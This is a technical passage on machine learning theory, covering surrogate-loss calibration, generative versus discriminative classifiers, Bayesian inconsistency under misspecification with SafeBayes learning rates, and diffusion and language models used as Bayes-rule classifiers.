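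Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, identified exactly which losses can replace the error count in this way. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, at every input where one label is more probable, every score favouring the less probable label has a higher expected loss than the best score. If the loss is calibrated, a classifier's error rate is guaranteed to approach the Bayes error as its expected loss approaches the lowest possible value. This guarantee fails on some problems if the loss is not calibrated.

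A convex loss passes the test exactly when, as a function of the margin, it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. Log loss, the hinge loss and the exponential loss all pass. A loss of e^(−s) for positive margins s and e^(−2s) for negative ones decreases everywhere but fails because it has a kink at zero. With this loss, if the positive label has a probability of 40%, the score with the lowest expected loss is exactly zero, which favours neither label.

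Bartlett and colleagues also showed that the square root in bounds like Zhang's often makes them looser than necessary. If the label probabilities are always at least a fixed distance from one half, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess loss.

These guarantees compare a classifier with the best function of any kind. Within a restricted family, such as linear rules, minimising a calibrated loss may not give the lowest error. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) proved in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that this can happen with every convex loss. For any nonzero error of the best linear rule, however small, there is a distribution on which the linear rule that minimises the loss is wrong almost all the time.

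Their proof uses the four-point arrangement with adjustable distances. If a share ν of the examples lies D times as far out as the rest, logistic regression reverses its direction once νD exceeds 1 − ν. For example, when 1% of the examples lie more than 99 times as far out as the rest, its error rate is 99%, although another linear rule has an error rate of 1%.

A guarantee is possible if some linear rule leaves a margin. Scale the inputs so that none is further than 1 from the origin, and suppose that a linear rule classifies all but a share ν of examples correctly and at a distance of at least M from its boundary. Minimising the hinge loss, with a matching limit on the size of the weights, then gives an error rate below

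(1 + 1/M) ν

With a margin M of 0.1 and ν = 1%, the bound is 11%. In the four-point example, M is also 0.1 after scaling but ν is 10%, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

No convex loss can improve on the hinge-loss guarantee by more than a factor of two in the worst case. Ben-David and colleagues derive lower bounds that, as margins shrink, grow at the same rate for log loss as for hinge loss, but exponentially for exponential loss. Logistic regression is therefore not an especially bad choice among practical methods, but the discriminative limit that Ng and Jordan describe holds only if the distribution is favourable or the family of classifiers is richer than linear rules.

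### How reliable are the two regimes?

Xue and Titterington repeated the 15 experiments, again with 1,000 splits, and concluded that the two regimes "may not be so reliable". For the continuous datasets they also tried full LDA. They found two regimes as follows:

| Comparison with logistic regression | Datasets with two regimes |
|---|---|
| LDA with a diagonal covariance matrix | 8 of 8 |
| LDA with a full covariance matrix | 6 of 8 |
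| Naive Bayes on discrete features | 3 of 7 |

The results for the diagonal model, the continuous version of naive Bayes, thus support the original claim in every case. The evidence is weakest for discrete data, where the samples were often tiny. One dataset without a crossing, on fitting contact lenses, has only 24 examples, and another has 106 examples but 57 features, each with several possible values.

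Xue and Titterington then simulated 16 datasets with two features each. When the data fitted the assumptions of one of the LDA models, LDA did best at every training size they tried. When the data were strongly skewed, logistic regression generally did better, and there was no convincing sign that LDA approached its own limit faster. The predicted crossing did not appear in either case.

The first result does not contradict Ng and Jordan, because a correct generative model has the same limiting error as logistic regression, so logistic regression need not overtake it. The second is an exception to the pattern but does not contradict the theorem, since the difference between d and log d matters little with two features. Xue and Titterington observe that these orders of growth also omit the constants, which determine whether the error curves cross within the available range of training sizes.

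They also object to pairing naive Bayes with logistic regression. Only naive Bayes assumes independent features, so a comparison between the two cannot stand for all generative and discriminative classifiers. This is a sound objection to generalising the result, but it does not invalidate the comparison for binary features, where both methods choose among linear rules. They advise choosing between the approaches according to whether one has more confidence in the model of p(x,y) or in the model of p(y|x).

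Later experiments mostly agree with the original curves. Terner and colleagues repeated six of the continuous comparisons with 200 splits at each training size and got curves of the same general shape, with minor differences. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) found that, on datasets with many examples and no missing features, logistic regression was more accurate than naive Bayes in every case but one.

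In their simulations with 32 features, however, Terner and colleagues found that naive Bayes seemed to have the lower limiting error when the distributions were Gaussian or close to it. The classes had different covariance matrices, so the optimal boundary was curved. Naive Bayes could fit a curved boundary because the software they used lets it estimate a separate variance for each class, while logistic regression on the raw features could fit only a linear one. The two classifiers were therefore not a generative-discriminative pair.

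### Many classes and pretrained features

A common way to reuse a large pretrained neural network is to freeze it and train only a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, on its internal activations. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked whether naive Bayes could replace logistic regression in this setting when labelled examples are scarce.

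They extended the theory to any fixed number of classes and analysed logistic regression as people train it in practice, by minimising log loss. Under their assumptions, naive Bayes again needs on the order of log d examples, and logistic regression needs on the order of d. The conditions for naive Bayes resemble the original ones: every pair of classes must differ in a fixed fraction of the features, and the log-odds must not vary too much.

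For logistic regression, the new assumption is that the best linear model's log loss is within a small amount ν of the lowest possible. This rules out cases like the four-point example, but it also limits the guarantee to excess errors of at least √(2ν). If ν is 0.005, the theorem does not guarantee an error closer than 10 percentage points to its limit. Zheng and colleagues could not check the assumption directly without the true label probabilities, so they relied on theoretical work suggesting that pretrained features make classes nearly separable by linear rules.

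Their bound on the excess log loss of logistic regression also grows with the number of classes K. It is of order √(K³d/n), so doubling K multiplies the number of examples needed to keep the bound the same by eight. Because this is an upper bound, the number of examples actually needed may grow more slowly.

The experiments used seven pretrained vision networks and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR10 with 10 classes and CIFAR100 with 100. Zheng and colleagues drew five random training samples at each size. In all 14 combinations of network and dataset, naive Bayes approached its own limiting error faster than logistic regression did. But reaching a limit sooner does not make a classifier more accurate if the limit is high, and the two regimes appeared in only about half of the combinations. (Neural text classifiers also show a more complicated pattern than two regimes, in which model size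 matters too, according to *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025).)

Unlike in the 2001 experiments, Zheng and colleagues penalized the weights of logistic regression. They set the penalty's strength to reproduce published results on the full training data, so it may not be the best strength for a small sample. The advantage of naive Bayes on small training sets might therefore shrink if one tuned the penalty at every training size.

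The crossing appeared mostly with the three networks pretrained on labelled or captioned images, and less often with the four pretrained on images alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the first group's features vary more within each class and differ more between classes, both of which speed up naive Bayes in their theory. Their measurements on CIFAR10 support this only in part. Each network's smallest within-class variance across features ranged from 0.0017 to 0.0048 in the first group, but the two highest values, 0.0064 and 0.0079, were in the second. The measure of difference between classes was high for two networks in the first group but only 0.004 for the third, among the lowest of all seven.

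## Bayesian learning that never settles on the best classifier

The misspecified models described so far converge to a limit, though it may be a poor classifier. Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem in which Bayesian learning never settles on the best available classifier. Even when a good classifier has prior probability arbitrarily close to 1, worse classifiers end up with almost all the posterior probability, no matter how large the sample grows.

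Ho and Salimans cite this theorem to support their remark that classifiers derived by Bayes' rule can be inconsistent. But Grünwald and Langford start with a set of ready-made classifiers, turn each into a model of p(y|x), and use Bayes' rule to weigh these models against one another. They do not use it to invert p(x|y), so the theorem does not by itself cover implicit classifiers.

### Turning classifiers into probability models

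A classifier c outputs only a label, whereas Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each candidate. Grünwald and Langford use a standard conversion, which assumes that c is wrong with the same probability θ at every input:

p(y|x) = 1 − θ if c(x) = y, and θ otherwise

Each classifier has its own noise rate θ. If c mislabels k of m training examples, the posterior probability of c and θ together is proportional to

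P(c) P(θ) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

where P(c) is the prior probability that c is the best classifier. The distribution of the inputs is the same for every candidate, so it cancels.

The likelihood is highest at θ = k/m. With base-2 logarithms, which give a result in bits, minus the log of the posterior is then roughly

cost of c = log₂ [1/P(c)] + m H(k/m)

H(e) = e log₂ (1/e) + (1 − e) log₂ [1/(1 − e)]

plus terms that grow only like log m. The most probable classifier is the one with the lowest cost. H is the entropy of a biased coin, which is 0 for a classifier with no training errors and 1 for one that errs half the time.

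The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which favours the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data, leads to almost the same formula. To send the labels to someone who already has the inputs, one can send a code for the classifier, which takes log₂ [1/P(c)] bits, and then a list of the examples it gets wrong, which takes about m H(k/m) bits. Grünwald and Langford prove their result for MDL, for the most probable classifier, and for the full Bayesian classifier, which averages the predictions of all the models.

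### One good classifier and infinitely many bad ones

In this problem, each input is an infinite list of yes-or-no features x₀, x₁, x₂, …, and classifier c_j outputs feature x_j. A fair coin determines the label. Feature x₀ matches the label 80% of the time, so c₀, the good classifier, has an error rate of 0.20.

Suppose 70% of examples are hard and the rest are easy. On a hard example, each of the other features is a separate coin toss, independent of the label. On an easy example, they all equal the label. Every classifier other than c₀ therefore has an error rate of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

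In a sample of m examples, about 0.7m are hard. A given bad classifier guesses them all correctly with a probability of about 2^(−0.7m). Since there are infinitely many bad classifiers, about one of the first 2^(0.7m) can be expected to guess them all correctly. Under the priors in the theorem, a classifier's probability falls only slightly faster than one over its position in the list, so specifying a classifier that far down takes about 0.7m bits.

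| | Good classifier | Luckiest bad classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Error rate on the sample | 0.20 | 0 |
| Bits per example to name the classifier | 0 | 0.700 |
| Bits per example to list its errors | 0.722 | 0 |
| Total | 0.722 | 0.700 |

The number of bits needed to specify the good classifier is fixed, so per example it shrinks to zero. The lucky classifier still has a shorter total code length, by 0.022 bits per example, so the total difference grows with the sample. It is also badly overconfident, since its estimated noise rate is close to zero while its true error rate is 35%.

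Any given bad classifier soon makes a mistake on new data, but by then another one further down the list has made no mistakes. The posterior therefore keeps favouring bad models, although van Ommen (2015) points out in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* that the model it favours keeps changing.

With these numbers, the effect appears only in large samples. One prior that Grünwald and Langford suggest divides the classifiers into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and gives each member of the group of size 2ᵃ a probability of 2⁻ᵃ/(a(a + 1)). The factor a(a + 1) adds a small penalty. At 1,000 examples, the expected lead is only about 3 bits, far less than it varies between samples. At 10,000 it is about 190 bits, or two standard deviations, and at 100,000 it is more than seven standard deviations. If the bad classifiers had an error rate of 0.25 instead, with half the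 examples hard, the lead would already be about seven standard deviations at 1,000 examples.

The construction is still extreme in scale, because finding a classifier with a perfect record on even 100 training examples requires searching through about 2⁷⁰ (10²¹) classifiers.

A rule that looked at all the features could do better than the good classifier. It would follow the other features when they all agree, since the example is then easy, and follow x₀ when they disagree. It would err only on the hard examples, which make up 70% of the data, and on 20% of those, so the Bayes error is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The theorem concerns the best error within the class, which is 0.20, and Bayesian learning reaches neither error rate.

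### How large the loss can be

If the good classifier has an error rate of μ, the error rate of the most probable classifier can come arbitrarily close to H(μ)/2, because the share of hard examples is twice the error rate of the bad classifiers. The lucky one among them becomes the most probable as long as this share is below H(μ). For μ = 0.20 the limit is 0.361, which is 0.161 above the good classifier's error rate. This is the widest gap the construction allows for any μ, although the ratio of the two error rates is larger when μ is smaller.

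A proof for full Bayesian averaging needs a modified problem, because it must rule out that the good classifier decides the prediction when the others are split. In the modified problem, all classifiers, including the good one, guess at random on hard examples. On easy examples, the good classifier is always right, while the bad ones are sometimes wrong, all on the same examples.

Suppose 40% of examples are hard and the bad classifiers are wrong on one easy example in twelve. The good classifier has an error rate of 0.20 and the bad ones 0.25. A bad classifier that happened to guess every hard example correctly errs on about 5% of the sample. Naming this classifier takes 0.400 bits per example and correcting its errors takes 0.286, for a total of 0.686, compared with 0.722 for the good classifier. The bad classifiers all err on the same easy examples, so averaging them does not correct those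 errors. The Bayesian classifier errs on half the hard examples and one-twelfth of the easy ones, or 25% of the total.

The same construction works for any bad error rate below 0.2586, so an error of 0.258 is attainable. The next table gives the limits for other values of μ.

| Best classifier's error | Limit for the most probable classifier | Limit proved for full averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
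| 5% | 14.3% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 23.4% | 14.6% |
| 20% | 36.1% | 25.9% |
| 30% | 44.1% | 34.9% |

Grünwald and Langford strongly suspect that full averaging can do as badly as the most probable classifier, but they have no proof.

They also proved an upper bound on how often the Bayesian classifier errs. Suppose it predicts each label from the examples before it. Whenever it is wrong, it gave the true label a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that example is at least 1 bit. Over m examples, its total log loss can exceed that of the good classifier, about m H(μ) bits for error rate μ, by at most a slowly growing term. In the long run, it therefore makes at most H(μ) mistakes per example. For μ = 1% the bound is 8.1%, so averaging cannot fail completely when a very good classifier is available. For μ = 20% the bound is 72%, which is uninformative because it is worse than guessing.

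### What the failure requires

This failure requires a set of classifiers with infinite capacity, meaning that for every sample size there are inputs that its members can label in every possible way. With a finite set, or one of limited capacity, no worse classifier can keep matching the best one by chance as the sample grows, so the posterior settles on the best classifier. Grünwald and Langford note that even with a finite set of n classifiers, Bayesian learning does worse than a consistent alternative as long as the sample is smaller than about log n.

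The prior must also decrease slowly. If P(c_j) falls like 1/jᵈ, the limit for the most probable classifier drops from H(μ)/2 to H(μ)/(2d). For d = 2 and μ = 20%, the limit is 18%, which is below the good classifier's error, so the failure no longer follows from the argument. For μ = 1%, the limit is 2.0%, still twice the optimum. Slowly decreasing priors are not unusual. MDL theory recommends them when the hypotheses have no natural grouping, because they make the description of a distant hypothesis as short as possible.

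Bayesian learning would still fail, with probability 1, if the good classifier c₀ were drawn at random from the prior itself. The prior would then be exactly right about which classifier is best, so the failure is not due to a bad guess about that.

Finally, the probability models must be misspecified. If one of them were the true p(y|x), a 1949 theorem by Doob would guarantee that the posterior concentrates on it, since the set of models can be made countable. In the example, the models are wrong because they assume a constant noise rate and ignore the information in the other features about the label.

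The proof also works when the misspecification is milder. Suppose the good classifier is always right on easy examples and errs on 29% of hard ones, which again gives an overall error rate of 0.20. It is now the Bayes-optimal classifier, and the only false assumption is that the classifier's errors are equally likely at every input. Grünwald and Langford can also make the KL divergence between the true distribution and the closest model as small as they like.

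The model closest in KL divergence is the good classifier with a noise rate of 0.20, because H(e) increases with the error rate e up to one half. The posterior does not converge to this model, even though it also has the lowest error rate.

### A consistent alternative

The same prior can support a method that works. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of every classifier in the set is at most

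error rate on the sample + √{(ln [1/P(c)] + ln [1/δ]) / (2m)}

This is the Occam's razor bound, which Blumer and colleagues published in 1987. It starts with a bound on how far one classifier's sample error can differ from its true error, then sums over all classifiers, giving a wider margin to those with a low prior probability. Grünwald and Langford set δ to 1/m and choose the classifier with the smallest bound. They prove that its error rate converges to the best-in-class error for every distribution and every prior that gives each classifier some probability.

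In the original example with 10,000 training examples, the good classifier scores about 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22, while the lucky one scores about 0 + 0.49. Under the bound, a perfect record is weak evidence if finding it took a search through 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ classifiers. The posterior also accounts for that search, but it weighs the 0.70 bits against H(0.20) = 0.722 instead of against the error rate of 0.20.

### Objections from a Bayesian point of view

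Grünwald and Langford answer the objection that Bayesian inference was not designed for models known to be wrong. They argue that people use it this way all the time in classification, because they seldom know how the noise arises. Even someone who knows that the noise rate varies may be unable to put every possible pattern of variation into the prior.

Diaconis and Freedman had already given well-known examples in 1986 of Bayesian inference being inconsistent with correctly specified models. Their examples need uncountably many distributions and a prior that puts extremely little probability near the true distribution. Grünwald and Langford's example needs only countably many distributions, and its prior can heavily favour the best model, but it requires misspecification.

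The conversion from classifiers to probability models is more open to dispute. It is a special case of the logistic transformation, which is standard for classifiers with real-valued outputs, such as neural networks, but had less precedent for classifiers that output only a label. When Grünwald and Langford asked three "professing Bayesians" how they would proceed with the set of classifiers, all three chose the same conversion. People who work with decision trees usually estimate a separate noise rate in each leaf. Trees of unlimited depth can then represent any p(y|x), which removes the misspecification, but such a large family may need far more data.

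They respond to the complaint that the problem is unnatural by agreeing that nobody is likely to meet it in practice, and they conclude that more research should establish which kinds of misspecification are harmful. The theorem is thus best read as a proof that no general guarantee exists, and it does not show how often Bayesian classifiers fail on real data.

### Why allowing mixtures does not solve the problem

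Consistency theorems for misspecified models often assume that the family is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Grünwald and Langford give a small example in which meeting this assumption, by adding all the averages to the family and putting the prior on the larger set, would make the classifier worse.

The construction uses three yes-or-no features and three classifiers, each of which outputs a different feature. For each example, one feature chosen at random equals the label, and the other two share the result of a single coin toss. Each classifier is right whenever its feature is the chosen one and half the time otherwise, so its error rate is 1/3.

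The weighted average closest to the truth in KL divergence gives the three classifiers equal weight and assumes no noise.

| Shared coin toss | Share of examples | Features that equal the label | Probability given to the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | 1/2 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Differs from the label | 1/2 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |

When the toss differs from the label, the average favours the wrong label, so its error rate is 1/2. Its expected log loss, however, is ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits, which is lower than the H(1/3) = 0.92 bits of the best single classifier. Enlarging the family makes convergence more likely, but the limit has a lower log loss and a higher error rate.

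When the features disagree, the odd one out is always right. A rule that followed this pattern would make no errors, but no average of the three models favours the odd one out in every such case.

### Lowering the learning rate

A different repair keeps the family and reduces the influence of the data. It raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

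The result is a generalized posterior. Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged.

In the original example, η multiplies the number of bits needed to encode the errors but not the number needed to name a classifier. At η = 0.5, the total is 0.361 bits per example for the good classifier and still 0.700 for the bad classifier that makes no errors on the data. Some bad classifiers that do make errors now have totals below 0.700, because they appear earlier in the list, but none has a total below about 0.447. The good classifier therefore becomes the most probable. Even η = 0.9 is enough in this example, since the good classifier's total is then 0.650 bits and the lowest total among the bad ones is about 0.696.

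Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, explain why a lower rate can help more generally. Let p be the true distribution, f_θ(y|x) a model in the family and f* the model closest to the truth. For each θ, define

g_θ(x,y) = p(x,y) [f_θ(y|x) / f*(y|x)]^η

Under suitable conditions, the total probability under every g_θ is at most 1 when η is small enough. Ordinary Bayesian inference with the g_θ then gives exactly the generalized posterior, because p and f* cancel. For the closest model the ratio is 1 and g_θ equals p, so the new family is correctly specified and the usual consistency theorems apply. Learning is slower, however, roughly as if only a fraction η of the examples were available.

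How small η must be depends on the unknown distribution. The natural Bayesian response is to choose the η whose averaged predictions would have had the lowest log loss on the data. This tends to pick a value close to 1 even when a lower one is necessary, because an average of bad models can have a low log loss.

SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, reverses the order of the two operations. For each η on a grid, it goes through the examples one at a time, computes the generalized posterior from the earlier examples, and averages the models' individual log losses on the next example over that posterior. It then selects the η with the lowest total. An average of losses is low only if most of the posterior probability lies on models that predict well individually, so SafeBayes does not favor an η whose posterior predicts well only because the models' errors cancel out in the mixture.

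### Regression with easy examples

Grünwald and van Ommen tested the method on linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. The models used up to 50 input variables and assumed Gaussian noise with a constant variance. In the data, the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise.

In the misspecified version, about half the examples, chosen by coin toss, had all inputs and the outcome set to exactly zero. These easy examples lie on the true regression line, so they look harmless. The remaining examples had twice the noise variance of those in the correctly specified version, which kept the overall noise level the same. The family still contained the true regression line, and its only false assumption was that the noise was equally strong everywhere.

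Standard Bayesian averaging did very well with the correct model but badly with the wrong one, where it favoured models with far too many variables and underestimated its own errors. According to van Ommen, its expected squared error was about three times that of the best model until the sample reached 100 examples, and then it recovered slowly. Recovery took longer when up to 100 variables were available, although adding variables made no difference when the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with infinitely many variables, but this is an extrapolation from experiments, whereas the classification result is a theorem.

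SafeBayes had only slightly higher error than standard averaging when the model was correct, and far lower error when the model was wrong. It needed about twice as many examples to reach a given error with the wrong model as with the correct one, as one would expect when half of the examples carry little information. In a similar experiment with polynomials, SafeBayes selected a learning rate of about 0.4.

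The failure is caused by what Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression, where the average of the models has a much lower log loss than the best single model. The averaged prediction has a small variance at zero, where the easy examples lie, and a larger variance elsewhere. No single model in the family can reproduce this pattern. After about 90 examples, the total log loss of the average was more than 30 below that of the best model. If the model and prior were right, the probability of a gap this large would be less than e⁻³⁰. Standard Bayesian averaging is therefore a good choice if only log loss matters, but its individual models predict poorly and the regression line it implies is far from the true one. Van Ommen notes that hypercompression can also explain the classification result.

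In the longer 2014 version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen also report serious problems with other common methods, including cross-validation and the criteria AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for its number of parameters. When the noise variance is fixed and all 50 variables are in use, lowering η is equivalent to strengthening ridge regression's penalty on large coefficients. Cross-validation picks a suitable penalty when it uses squared error, but not when it uses log loss.

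The data were deliberately unfavourable. When the easy examples lay elsewhere and were also slightly noisy, the same effects appeared but were smaller. Grünwald and van Ommen also mention 2016 work by de Heide in which SafeBayes did substantially better than standard Bayesian inference on several real datasets, so the problem also occurs outside constructed examples.

### What a learning rate cannot repair

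A lower learning rate helps the posterior find the model closest to the truth in KL divergence. It does not help if that model is itself a poor classifier, as with the duplicated feature in naive Bayes. In the supplement to their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend replacing the log loss with the loss one cares about. For classification this gives

posterior ∝ P(c) exp(−η × number of training errors)

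If one fixes the noise rate θ instead of estimating it, the constant-noise model has this form with η = ln [(1 − θ)/θ]. For example, a noise rate of 0.20 gives η = 1.39. Assuming a particular noise rate therefore also sets the learning rate, perhaps unintentionally.

The guarantees for SafeBayes were also incomplete in 2017. The proof required a fixed bound on the ratio of the probabilities that any two models give the same outcome, and Gaussian regression violates this condition. The proof also covered only an average of the posteriors at all earlier sample sizes, not the final posterior. A practical drawback is that the chosen η depends on the order of the examples, even when that order is arbitrary.

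More recent work on learning rates often aims instead to give the posterior the right width. Even when a misspecified posterior concentrates on the closest model, its intervals can be too narrow. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives an explicit formula for η by matching the large-sample posterior to a Gaussian whose covariance remains valid when the model is wrong. For one important choice of weights, the resulting η is never larger than that of an existing method based on Fisher information, so the posterior is at least as wide. In numerical examples, the intervals tended to miss the target less often. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) also matches variances, which it estimates from the effect of slightly reweighting each observation. Neither criterion directly tests for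 the failure that Grünwald and Langford found, in which the posterior does not concentrate on the best model.

Others have returned to learning η from data. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) uses a calibration sample to give η a posterior distribution. At two extremes of misspecification, the best values of η were 0 and 1, the ends of its range. Since this approach scores averaged predictions, the warning about hypercompression may apply to it too. Another option is to compare the observed data with data simulated from the posterior, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) describes an exact degeneracy in Gaussian models that limits what can be learned about η this way.

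Detecting that a model is wrong may be easier than choosing the right learning rate η for it. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) applied a statistical test to three regression tasks with seven learning rates between 1/8 and 8. At every rate, the test rejected the misspecified models and gave no strong evidence against the correct ones.

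## Diffusion and language models used as classifiers

Naive Bayes and LDA are usually too simple to describe their data well. Diffusion models and language models describe images and text far better, and Bayes' rule can turn them into classifiers in the same way. They raise different difficulties, because computing their likelihoods exactly can be slow or impossible, and the label accounts for only a tiny part of each likelihood.

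### Classification by denoising error

To train a diffusion model, one mixes an image x with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = a x + s ε, with a² + s² = 1

and fits a neural network to predict ε from the noisy image x_t, the noise level t and a label or caption c. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used such networks as classifiers without any further training. Their method, Diffusion Classifier, has four steps:

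1. Draw a noise level and some noise, and compute the noisy image.
2. Predict the noise once under each candidate label.
3. Record the squared error of each prediction.
4. Repeat with new draws, average the errors for each label, and pick the label with the smallest average.

The earlier Gaussian example, with class means of +1 and −1 and a variance of 1, shows why this works. The best possible prediction of the noise under a class with mean c is s(x_t − ac). Its squared error, averaged over the noise, is

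a⁴ + a²s²(x − c)²

The error under the negative label therefore exceeds the error under the positive label by 4a²s²x, which has the right sign at every noise level. The difference is largest when signal and noise have equal weight (a² = ½), where it equals x. At a² = 0.99 it is only 0.04x. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs of pets. When they used a single noise level, an intermediate one gave the highest accuracy.

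Weighting each level by the change in log(a²/s²) and adding up half the differences gives exactly 2x, the log-odds found earlier. So with a perfect network and the right weights, denoising errors contain the same information as the class densities.

### What the method approximates

Computing p(x|c) exactly would require summing over every sequence of noisy images that could lead to x, so Diffusion Classifier replaces log p(x|c) with the evidence lower bound. The gap between the two is a KL divergence that can differ from label to label, so the label with the highest bound may not have the highest likelihood.

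The bound prescribes a different weight for each noise level, but Li and colleagues weight all levels equally, as the usual training loss does. Any positive weights lead to the same decision in the Gaussian example, but with a real network the choice affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, equal weights gave an accuracy of 79.1% and the weights from the bound gave 74.0%. Changing the weights also changes the gaps between the labels' scores, so one should not read these scores as calibrated probabilities.

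The averages are also estimates from random draws. Li and colleagues use the same draws for every label, which removes most of the random variation from the comparison. Suppose the Gaussian example had 1,000 extra pixels with the same distribution in both classes. At a² = ½ and x = 0.5, the expected difference in error is 0.5. If each label had separate noise draws, the extra pixels would give this difference a standard deviation of about 27 per draw. With shared noise, the errors from the extra pixels cancel and the standard deviation is 1. Averaging 16 shared draws is therefore as precise as averaging about 12,000 separate ones.

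### The cost of many classes

With N draws and C candidate labels, the network has to run N × C times per image. Li and colleagues used 250 draws for each of the 1,000 classes in their main ImageNet result, so classifying one image took 250,000 runs, compared with one for an ordinary classifier.

Eliminating unlikely labels early reduces the computation. To classify a photograph from a dataset of 37 pet breeds, Li and colleagues tried each breed 25 times, kept the five with the smallest errors, and tried those another 225 times. These 2,050 runs take 18 seconds on one graphics card, whereas trying every breed 250 times would take 9,250 runs. Classifying a single ImageNet photograph with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from captions, still took about 1,000 seconds.

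Reducing the computation in each run can make the classifier less accurate even if it hardly affects the images the model generates. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *BiGain*, tested methods that merge or drop similar image patches inside the network. On the pet photographs, one popular method saved about 10% of the computation but lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 73.0%. Liu and colleagues' own version, which merges smooth areas first and preserves edges and textures, reached 78.4% with a similar saving.

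### Scoring text and image tokens

Language models do not need a bound. They split a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give the probability of each token given the ones before it. If the label comes first, the log-likelihood of the text under label y is

log p(x|y) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1), y)

A language model computes the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a text, given a label, in one run of the network. Their sum is the log-likelihood of the text under that label, so classification takes one run per label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* conditions the model on the label by replacing the usual start-of-text token with a special token for the class.

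If the label instead comes after the text, the network predicts it directly in a single run, without Bayes' rule. Both orders model the joint distribution p(x,y), but only the label-first order gives an implicit classifier.

The same approach works for images after another network has converted them into tokens. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, represent each image by 256 tokens. Most models of this type predict the tokens row by row, but Sudakov and colleagues use RandAR, which accepts any order. They score each label under 20 random orders and average the log-likelihoods. With 1,000 classes, this takes 20,000 runs of the model per image. They measured speeds up to 25 times that of a diffusion classifier.

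Using several orders improves accuracy. In a comparison of medium-sized models, accuracy on ImageNet was 70.1% with a fixed row-by-row order, 67.0% with one random order and 76.9% with 20 random orders. A map of the image regions that supported the correct label showed isolated parts of an object with one order and more of its overall shape with 20.

The average of log-likelihoods is again a lower bound, here on the log of the average likelihood. With the largest model and 20 orders, the bound gave 81.3% accuracy, while the direct estimate of the log-likelihood gave 76.0%. Sudakov and colleagues suggest that the bound does better because it matches the training loss. Another likely reason is that the order with the highest likelihood dominates the direct estimate, so the other 19 contribute little.

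### Why a good density can classify badly

In both experiments, a score further from the true likelihood gave a better classifier. This is less surprising given that an image carries much more information than its label.

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. A good model typically uses about 3 bits per dimension, or about 9,200 bits for the whole image. A label with ten equally frequent values carries at most log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. An error of 0.001 bits per dimension adds up to 3.1 bits, nearly as much information as the label carries. Two models whose likelihoods differ by that amount would look equally good as density models, yet one might classify almost perfectly and the other barely better than chance.

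Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) derived this in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* by splitting the log loss into a part for the inputs and a part for the label. With C classes, ignoring the label entirely adds only log C to the loss. This is still more than zero, so a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data would learn to use the label. In practice, however, describing textures and backgrounds even slightly better can almost always raise the likelihood more than using the label would.

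Fetaya and colleagues tested this with normalizing flows, invertible networks that map images to a simple distribution. Flows give exact likelihoods, so they avoid the approximations of a diffusion classifier. Fetaya and colleagues gave each class its own Gaussian and compared ordinary maximum likelihood with two alternatives on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The first alternative added a classification loss, and the second added that loss and also reserved some of the network's internal dimensions for the label.

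| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Added classification loss | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Reserved dimensions | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

Fewer bits mean a better density, so on CIFAR-10 the model with the best density was by far the worst classifier. Raising the accuracy from 56.8% to 84.0% added 0.06 bits per dimension, or about 180 bits per image. That is more than 50 times the information a label can carry at most, so the classification loss must have made the model describe the images worse as well.

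The added loss was

−(1/D) log p(x|y) − log p(y|x)

where D is the number of dimensions. In the weighted objective of Bouchard and Triggs, this corresponds to setting α to about 1/3,000 for CIFAR-10, which is close to purely discriminative training.

The strength of the label signal depends on how much of an image's variation is unrelated to its class. Fetaya and colleagues showed this by placing MNIST digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10. The digits were as easy to recognise as before, and a flow with the added classification loss still reached 98% accuracy. But its negative log-likelihood rose from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per dimension, and it showed the same weaknesses as the CIFAR-10 model when tested on unusual images.

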